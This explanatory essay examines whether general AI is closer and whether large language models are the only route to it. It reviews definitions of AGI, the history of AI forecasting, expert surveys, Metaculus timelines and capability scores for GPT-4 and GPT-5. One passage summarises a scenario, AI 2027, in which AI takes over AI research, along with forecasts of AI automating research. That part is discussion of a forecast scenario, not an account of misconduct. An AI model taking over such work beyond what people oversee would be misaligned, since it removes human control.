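# Whether general AI is closer than before, and whether large language models are the only route to it

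## What "general AI", "closer" and "large language model" mean

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that matches a capable adult at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build one within about a decade. Their main tool is the large language model (LLM), a neural network that first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. ChatGPT is the best-known product that runs on one.

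People often claim both that general AI is closer now than ever before and that large language models (LLMs) are the only way to reach it. These claims need separate tests, because a field can advance quickly using one method even if other methods would also have worked, or if that method later stops improving before it reaches the goal. People also use the words in both claims to mean different things.

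The term "AGI" has two origins. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and could serve in essentially any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg independently coined the same term for a book by Ben Goertzel. The book put more weight on learning, and described AGI as able to learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. Definitions still differ on whether they emphasize what a system can do or what it can learn.

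### From base model to working system

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, describe the current recipe. It starts with pretraining. Developers feed a network a huge collection of human-made text, often with images and sound added, and at each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the average of

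−log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it).

This quantity measures surprise. With base-2 logarithms, it is 1 bit if the network gave the actual token a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability was 1/8. Its average over text outside the network's training data is the network's log-perplexity, and lower is better. Pretraining yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.

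Further training makes the base model useful. Developers show it example requests with good answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes attempts and those that earn reward become more likely. The model may earn reward for a correct final number or a program that passes its tests. RL of this kind produces a reasoning model, an LLM that writes out long working before it answers. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the last year these later stages have begun to match and even overtake pretraining in the amount of compute they use. "Next-token predictor" is therefore a less complete description than it used to be of how a leading model gets its abilities.

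The developers freeze the model's weights after training, so using the model does not change them. The developers also build a harness around the model, which is software that gives it tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, looks up documents, stores notes and lets it try again after a failure.

So "LLM" can refer to the base model, the reasoning model or the whole system with its harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, since companies often do not disclose its inner workings and its parts may be hard to separate. They admit that, oddly, the same model then becomes more intelligent when someone writes better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Similarly, a system with a search engine can pass a memory test on historical events by looking up the answers. At a minimum, they would give the human participants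 the same tools.

How someone defines "LLM" can settle whether LLMs are enough for general AI before anyone looks at evidence. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, argues that LLMs are "necessary but insufficient" and proposes adding a control layer. The layer steers the model toward the patterns a task needs, checks whether the model's written reasoning supports its answer, keeps a record of earlier commitments, and coordinates several agents and decides when they should decline to answer. If this design worked, someone who uses "LLM" for the network alone would conclude that LLMs were not enough, while someone who uses it for the whole system could conclude from the same machine that they were.

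The meaning of "LLM" matters as much for whether LLMs are the only route to general AI. If any system containing a pretrained language network counts as an LLM, then so does a robot that uses one to plan its errands. Very few projects could then be counterexamples, so the claim that LLMs are the only route becomes harder to refute but less informative. It is clearest to use "LLM" only for the network, including any training after pretraining, and to name the harness separately.

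### Three kinds of definition, and an objection to the term

Definitions of general AI differ mainly in what they count as the achievement.

Economic definitions of general AI are based on the paid work a system can do. The best known, in OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *Position: Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) like that this definition could be used to measure performance and doesn't depend on how the machine works inside. But they object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price. They also point out that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so a fully capable machine could fail to qualify because a licensing law prevented its use.

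A cognitive definition counts abilities, whether or not anyone pays for them. Morris and colleagues grade systems by how many kinds of non-physical task they can do and how well they do them compared with people. An "Emerging" AGI performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and higher grades require the 90th percentile, the 99th, and finally better performance than any human. They consider "Competent AGI" the best match for many earlier definitions, and it is close to the sense of general AI given at the start. Their framework requires the ability to learn new skills but not a robot body. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "Emerging", but those systems are now three years old.

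*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and turns this into a percentage score based on tests that psychologists give people. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, learning and social cognition, and propose comparing a system's performance on each with that of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school.

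The choice between these groups of adults can change the result. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill in question, so for English writing the comparison group is adults fluent in English. Most adults in the world cannot translate Japanese, so a mediocre translation program easily outperforms the median adult but may do worse than the median translator. Two researchers could therefore agree on the quality of every translation and still report opposite results for the program.

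Some definitions of general AI are based on the ability to learn new skills. Murray Shanahan, in a 2015 book that Morris and colleagues discuss, described an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human." François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, goes further and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A model with frozen weights may know far more than any adult and still do poorly by this standard. It can use new information while that information is in its context, the text it is processing, but its weights don't change.

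*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies such definitions to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under the graded levels of Morris and colleagues, the psychological tests and the skill-learning standard. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be judged without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about today's systems, but they show that the same evidence can support opposite answers under different definitions.

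In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argue that current LLMs are already general AI. According to Erika Johnson's report for the university, they reason that no person is perfect or masters every subject, and few make revolutionary discoveries, so it would be unfair to demand these things of a machine. They also argue that a body is not essential, since Stephen Hawking interacted almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. They weigh the evidence in three tiers, as people do when they judge one another: ordinary conversation, then olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, then revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judge that leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we expect no more of people.

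This is a good answer to critics who demand perfection, but it is less convincing on learning. Johnson lists "instant learning" among the demands that the four consider excessive, and no human learns instantly. However, an ordinary adult does remember what a new job taught them last month, and it isn't a superhuman standard to ask the same of a machine. Under the tiers, a system gets credit for its strongest abilities, whereas Burnell and colleagues look at its weakest. They think a system below the median adult in even one faculty is likely to struggle in at least some real situations.

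Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, rejects the term "AGI" altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, argues that human intelligence is not general and so cannot define generality. Humans are good at what evolution needed them to be good at, and blind to the rest. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, whom a fairly ordinary program now beats. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper answers that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. It proposes replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that they do and also fill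 gaps in what they can do.

They may well be right about the word "general", but a machine still either can or cannot match a capable adult at nearly all cognitive tasks. One can ask how far off such a machine is without thinking it a sensible goal. Their complaint about measurement is harder to dismiss. A definition based on what a system can do needs an ever-longer list of tests, whereas one based on learning has a natural measure in how fast the system adapts to something new.

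### Four senses of "closer"

The simplest sense of "closer" is calendar time. In this sense, the claim that general AI is closer than ever is trivially true if general AI eventually arrives, because every day brings the date nearer, as it did in 1956. If general AI never arrives, the claim is false. No study of present systems can decide which is the case.

"Closer" can also mean that the gap between the best system's measured results and people's has narrowed. The answer then depends largely on whether one uses the average result or the weakest. A system may improve enormously at mathematics and coding while remembering the previous week no better than before. Its average rises, but its memory still keeps it from meeting a definition that requires every faculty.

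A third meaning of "closer" is that the expected remaining wait is shorter. Let M(t) be the arrival date that a well-informed forecaster gives in year t, typically the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. (Any chance of "never" would make the average infinite.) The wait is M(t) − t, which shrinks only if the forecast date slips by less than a year for each year that passes. This isn't guaranteed. For example, if each year brought a fixed 5 per cent chance of the decisive discovery, whatever had happened before, the average wait would be 1/0.05, or 20 years, and it would still be 20 years after 30 years without the discovery.

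Researchers may instead mean that fewer problems remain unsolved. Genewein and colleagues name several: handling a near-unlimited context, continual learning (gaining lasting knowledge and skills after deployment without losing old ones), and making robust decisions in interactive environments. This count is crude, since one problem may take a year to solve and another forty. It can also rise when better systems get far enough to fail in new ways.

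These measures can move in different directions. Suppose general AI will arrive in 2050. In 2030, the best system scores 40 out of 100 on a test where 100 is the adult level, researchers list three unsolved problems, and forecasters expect general AI in 2045. By 2035, the score has risen to 70, but researchers have solved one problem and discovered two more, so forecasters now expect general AI in 2055.

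| Sense of "closer" | 2030 | 2035 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time to actual arrival | 20 years | 15 years | Closer |
| Gap to the adult score | 60 points | 30 points | Closer |
| Expected remaining wait | 15 years | 20 years | Farther |
| Known unsolved problems | 3 | 4 | Farther |

In 2035, an optimist and a pessimist could each support their view with two correct figures from this table. A theoretical discovery might also persuade forecasters to bring their predicted date for general AI forward by a decade before any system's score had improved.

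### Enough, or the only way?

The sufficiency claim is that LLMs, developed further, will be enough to reach general AI. *How Far Are We from AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) puts this as a question in its subtitle, "Are LLMs All We Need?" The necessity claim is that general AI cannot be reached without LLMs, which is what "the only way" means. Neither claim implies the other. Rising LLM scores are evidence about sufficiency, but they are not evidence that a different kind of system would have failed.

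| Position | Are LLMs sufficient? | Are LLMs necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs are enough | Yes | Left open |
| LLMs need added parts | Not alone | Some say yes |
| LLMs must be replaced | No | No |
| Several routes would work | Possibly | No |

Those who think LLMs are enough expect the rest to come from more computing power and data, or from more RL on chains of reasoning. Genewein and colleagues offer them some theoretical support. Their argument starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that does best on average over all computable tasks, though no real computer can run it. Recent work suggests that AIXI's predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does, and that training a large network to reduce prediction error could in principle approach such a predictor. Adding planning would then produce a general agent. Genewein and colleagues say these arguments are neither complete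 nor conclusive. Brute-force approximations to AIXI also need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains, a problem the theory does not solve.

The same researchers report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe will not reach general AI without additions. They distinguish evolutions of the recipe, such as continual learning, from paradigm shifts, such as wholly new architectures. The boundary is not sharp even in their account, where world models (internal models that predict how an environment will change) appear both as a current research direction and, in explicit form, as a possible paradigm shift. A laboratory that added a world model to an LLM could say it had extended the LLM or begun to replace it.

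Chang also wants to add to LLMs, but unlike many in this camp, he argues outright that they are necessary for general AI. In one of his demonstrations, he gave LLMs two worked examples in which the minus sign meant "plus", and every leading model he tested then answered "8 − 3" with 11 instead of 5. He takes this as a sign that the models hold a great store of patterns which a small cue can redirect, and he argues that deliberate thought needs such a store to work on. He may be right, but his argument shows only that some rich store is necessary, and a network that had learned from video or from its own trial and error would also have one.

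LeCun would replace the LLM. He describes today's systems as all "System 1", the psychologists' label for fast, automatic thinking. Goldfeder and colleagues point to world models as a mechanism for planning and for transferring skills to new tasks. People who expect several routes to work don't have to take a side on whether to replace the LLM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defined AGI as any flexible and general intelligence and added that "there might be many", which leaves room for several routes.

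The necessity claim is the hardest to prove. One working general AI without a language model would refute it, and proving it would require ruling out methods that nobody has invented yet. The human brain is already evidence against it, since the brain reached general intelligence without training on internet text. A defender can reply that evolution had far more time than any engineer and that the claim concerns machines people can build. Many would fall back on a weaker claim, such as that LLMs are the fastest route or that they will help to design whatever comes after them. LLMs could help in this way even if the necessity claim is false, because LLM agents might write the code for a general AI that contains no language model.

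## Forecasts of human-level AI since the 1950s, and whether the expected wait has shortened

People have forecast human-level AI for about seventy years, and the dates predicted in many early forecasts have passed. Whether it is "closer", in the sense of a shorter expected wait, depends entirely on forecasters' judgement, so their past accuracy matters. If they have usually predicted it too early, today's forecasts of a short wait deserve less trust.

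### Earlier periods when general AI seemed near

In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, wrote that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer. Stuart Armstrong, who has studied AI forecasts, said in a talk that they had predicted AGI, or something near it, from a few months' work. That's a little unfair, because the organisers promised only progress on problems such as language and abstraction.

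In a 1957 talk, published the next year, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. They had some reason for confidence, because with Cliff Shaw they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program searched through chains of logical steps and used rules of thumb to skip unpromising ones. Simon and Newell expected the same method to work on harder problems, and in 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years."

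Search took far more computation on hard problems than on easy ones. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so looking 5 moves ahead means considering 30⁵, or about 24 million, sequences. Looking 10 moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, three decades after Simon and Newell's deadline. It could do nothing except play chess, so anyone who had expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent was also wrong.

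Optimists in the 1980s extrapolated from the commercial success of expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to choose the components for customers' computer orders, and in 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason over much larger stores of knowledge. But engineers had to obtain the rules by interviewing experts, and the rules interfered with one another as engineers added more. The programs also had no common sense outside their narrow subject and did not learn from their mistakes. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in the late 1980s.

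Experts have been too pessimistic about AI as well as too optimistic. By Armstrong's account, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was claiming nine years after Dartmouth that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses both Dartmouth and Dreyfus as case studies.

### What 95 old predictions have in common

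Famous mistakes are a biased sample, since people remember the embarrassing ones. To be more systematic, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, using the midpoint for a range and the year of 50 per cent likelihood for a forecast with a stated probability.

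The forecasts often differed by fifty years, but many predicted a similar wait from the time they were made. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala labelled as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 forecasts that had already failed were clustered in much the same way. If forecasters always answer "20 years", the expected wait never shrinks, however much research advances.

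They also tested the joke that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of those predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The study's best-known conclusion was that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this conclusion to a mistake in building and interpreting a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. The main clue was that their public dataset did not separate experts from non-experts. The percentages for each group are therefore also doubtful. Pooling the groups avoids deciding who was an expert, and 34 of the 95 forecasts (36 per cent) still fall in the 16-to-25-year band. This is weak evidence of a habit of predicting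 AI that far ahead, as Armstrong and Sotala said of the expert figure.

Most predictions in the database also come from people who chose to announce a date. When Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. His survey covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980, but Armstrong and Sotala seem to have entered it as a single prediction. The typical researcher of that time may have been more cautious than the public statements suggest.

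Armstrong and Sotala's most useful idea, which doesn't depend on the database, is the distinction between "grind", meaning lots of work and money, and "insight", meaning ideas that nobody has yet had. People can forecast grind tolerably well. Insight is much harder to forecast, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala accept forecasts based on grind only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed, and they found that this step was often missing. Simon and Newell had skipped it. Many of today's forecasters disagree about whether new insight is needed. Someone who thinks LLMs are sufficient can extrapolate from computing power and test scores, while someone who thinks that continual learning needs a discovery has little to extrapolate from.

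### The remaining wait, from 2012 to 2026

Surveys of experts are less biased towards people with bold opinions when the organiser chooses whom to ask. Müller and Bostrom ran such a survey in 2012 and 2013, and reposted it as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, which was then roughly 27 to 37 years away.

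AI Impacts, a research group, has asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions since 2016. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covered people who had recently published at two major conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every task by 2060. AI Impacts ran its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* fourteen months later, in October 2023, after ChatGPT's release. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the forecast date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A further round in December 2024 reportedly gave 2042, a wait of about 17 years.

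Metaculus is a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part and scores people on their accuracy. One of its questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), is about a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on two written exams and learn to play an old video game. A second, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a harder Turing test and also requires robotic skill, such as assembling a complicated model car. Because people can change their forecasts at any time, copies of the two pages from different dates show how the expected wait has changed.

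| Forecast | When made | Median date | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, better at every task | Mid-2022 | 2060 | 38 years |
| AI Impacts, better at every task | October 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Early 2020 | About 2051 | About 31 years |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Mid-2023 | January 2026 | 30 months |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
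| Metaculus, weakly general AI | October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | September 2027 or August 2028 | 13 or 25 months |
| Metaculus, general AI | August 2025 | July 2032 | 83 months |
| Metaculus, general AI | October 2025 | June 2033 | 92 months |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 | 75 months |

Copies of two Metaculus pages give different forecasts for weakly general AI as of July 2026. The question's own page gives 3 September 2027, while the site's list of AGI questions gives 23 August 2028. The expected wait therefore either shrank by about seven months over the preceding year or grew by about five.

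Nearly all of the fall in the expected wait happened between 2020 and 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast date about 25 years earlier than the one given in early 2020. No such AI had arrived by January 2026. In the three years since mid-2023, the wait has shortened by only 5 to 17 months, because the forecast date has kept moving later. The date for the harder question has also moved later. An older copy of the Metaculus page, from when fewer people had taken part, gave April 2030.

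AI could have advanced from 2023 to 2026 without meeting all the fixed conditions of a Metaculus question. Some may remain unmet because no company cares about the video game, or because nobody has arranged the required test. Still, the claim that forecasters keep bringing the date forward fits 2020 to 2023 better than the years since.

Some individual forecasters have changed their estimates much more sharply. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a couple of years. By the end of 2025 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the median date for an "automated coder" in late 2029. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought his date forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, so in three months his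 expected wait fell from about four years to a little over two. They gave two main reasons: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was doubling faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one.

That second number is largely a guess. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. They added two methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and their dates became only slightly earlier.

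Three months later the forecast dates moved again. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50 per cent. The update also gives a chance of between 35 and 65 per cent that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028, a standard well beyond general AI as defined here.

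This is a large change to base on one estimate, for which METR itself gave a range of 1.3 to 3. The estimate also exposed a problem with the forecasting model. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong somewhere and say they haven't settled where. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He also thinks that many people are only now catching up with evidence they had months ago. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the basis of these forecasts. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply, and that the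 gap is growing.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has barely changed his forecast since 2011. At the end of that year, he wrote on his blog that human-level AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 in *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he was still "comfortable" with that figure in September 2026. His expected wait has therefore fallen from 17 years to about two simply because time has passed.

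Legg has kept his estimate at 50 per cent for 15 years, even though only two years of the forecast period remain. If he had thought in 2011 that the chance of arrival was the same every year, then after 15 years without success he should have given the last two years only 1 − 0.5^(2/17), or about 8 per cent. To stay at 50 per cent, he must have expected success to come late in the period or seen a great deal of encouraging evidence since. The target may also have become easier, because his forecast is now for "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, including the ability to devise new scientific theories, three to six years later.

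In late November, Inc. Russia reported that Legg had raised his estimate to 65 per cent after a run of scientific results produced with AI. If the report is accurate, his median date is now before 2028 and has moved earlier for the first time in 15 years.

### Why the answers differ by decades

Some of the spread comes from wording. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. In 2023 the respondents gave 2047 for the tasks and 2116 for the occupations, though it is hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task. Earlier surveys had the same kind of gap, according to a discussion of the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. A 69-year gap between dates for much the same event is a good reason not to take either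 date literally. The change from one survey to the next is more informative. Both dates moved earlier, with the one for full automation of occupations going from 2164 to 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute's question is stricter than most. In spring 2026, it asked its panel of AI experts how likely it was that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance and, if it happens, expected it by 2050, a wait of 24 years. The difference from Legg's two years is partly disagreement about AI, but it also reflects the gap between "most people" and the 90th percentile, and the time a panel might take to agree that AGI exists.

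The choice of respondents also matters. AI Impacts surveyed 738 people from two conferences in 2022 and 2,778 from six venues in 2023, so some of the 13-year change could come from asking different researchers. AI Impacts found that most groups answered the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is evidence against a badly skewed sample that year, but the two years' samples could still differ. A panel that returns to the same people avoids this problem. Among experts who answered both the first and the eighth round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" grew from 38 to 53 per cent. That is a change of opinion within the same group, but it concerns AI's importance rather than when human-level AI will arrive.

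Company leaders predict the shortest waits, and they have reasons other than accuracy to do so. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 had cut his estimate to two or three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

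Recent results don't support trusting forecasters with nothing to sell over those with a commercial interest. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18.

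One forecast from the 2023 survey already looks far too cautious. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. Three years later, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude published a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof has so far passed its technical checks.

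So forecasters in the last few years have mostly underestimated progress, whereas Simon overestimated it. But Todd scored forecasts about the next year or two, on things people were already measuring. Simon and Newell could probably have predicted next year's theorem-proving programs quite well in 1957. They went wrong in predicting how soon such programs would lead to general intelligence, and nobody can score today's forecasters on that kind of prediction until general AI arrives or their dates pass. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, similarly found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

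### The AAAI survey and the 76 per cent

None of these surveys is directly about the route to general AI. Another survey, often cited by critics of LLMs, comes closer. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large scientific society, published it in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

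There were 475 respondents. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 67 per cent worked in academia and 53 per cent were in North America. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* adds that 19 per cent came from companies, and that 77 per cent prioritised AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of AGI. The sample may fairly represent opinion in university departments, but the people who train the largest models are a small part of it. They know more about unpublished results and also have a larger financial stake in the answer.

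The Decoder's headline describes the result too narrowly. The question covered all current approaches, including rivals to LLMs, so a respondent who doubted every existing method would have given the same answer as one who doubted only language models. The question was also about scaling, which means making the same thing bigger, and did not offer the option of an LLM with continual learning, a world model or better memory added. Someone who expected an LLM with one such addition to become general AI could honestly have answered "very unlikely". The panel also worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were still new.

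The 76 per cent is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the sufficiency claim, based on academic researchers' views from about two years ago. It is not evidence for or against the necessity claim. It also doesn't show when researchers expected the missing idea, since it would include those who expected it in 2027 and those who expected it in 2090.

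## Scores and trend lines since 2023

Unlike forecasts, test results measure AI systems that already exist, and they show large gains since 2023. But the size of the remaining gap between AI and people depends on how researchers combine different abilities into one number, and on which abilities they know how to test.

### A score out of 100

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models against the abilities of a well-educated adult. They took the abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and made ten from the rest. Each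 counts for 10 per cent of the total, so a system that matches the adult on all ten scores 100 per cent.

| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
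| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the end of a draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the flat shape that won't fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
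| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't set fixed questions, and anyone can test a model by hand and judge the answers. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a company to train on the test, but different assessors may give different marks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) cites a total of 58 per cent for GPT-5, although the ten scores above add up to 57.

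The score rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or about a point a month. At that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But the gains were uneven. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve, and those three areas account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. Ten of the 30 points gained came from vision and hearing, which the tested GPT-4 didn't have.

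Retrieval stayed at 4 because both models produced ideas fluently but often invented facts. One test question is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place.

The zero for memory storage means that neither model could appreciably retain new experience. The tests require a model to recall the topic of yesterday's conversation or the plot of a film from last weekend, or to make a spreadsheet in the format that the user explained earlier in the week. A model with frozen weights can do this only if something brings the old information back into its context. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) describes very long contexts and searches of stored text as ways to "fake persistence". A model with a harness that keeps notes could still pass many of these tests, so a current system's score would depend partly on whether the harness counts.

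Reynolds also objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage still earns 9 points for its speed, but it may not be generally intelligent at all if it cannot retain anything new.

If the weakest ability decided the score instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get 0. GPT-5 would still get 0 with full marks for every ability except memory storage, even though its average would be 90. Full marks for memory storage alone would raise its average only from 57 to 67, but would raise its lowest score from 0 to 30, which is its score for speed.

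This rule is too harsh as a measure of progress, because GPT-4, with four zeros, and GPT-5, with one, both fail it. It also makes a zero for reaction time as disqualifying as a zero for memory. But it is the better guide to whether general AI has arrived, because a definition that requires nearly every ability allows few zeros, if any.

Aguilera Briones points out that one strength of the score is that psychologists drew up its structure before anyone knew which parts would be easy for AI, so a company cannot quietly drop its worst results. However, the score measures breadth, not whether an ability carries over to unfamiliar conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues also don't state whether an ability counts if a system shows it only when prompted.

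Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 table for its frontier model. The evidence for models newer than GPT-5 comes from trend measures.

### How METR and Epoch draw their trend lines

Most benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, are useful for only a short time. Models soon get nearly everything right, and researchers write a harder test whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR avoids this problem by rating tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest are single steps in software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest are research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

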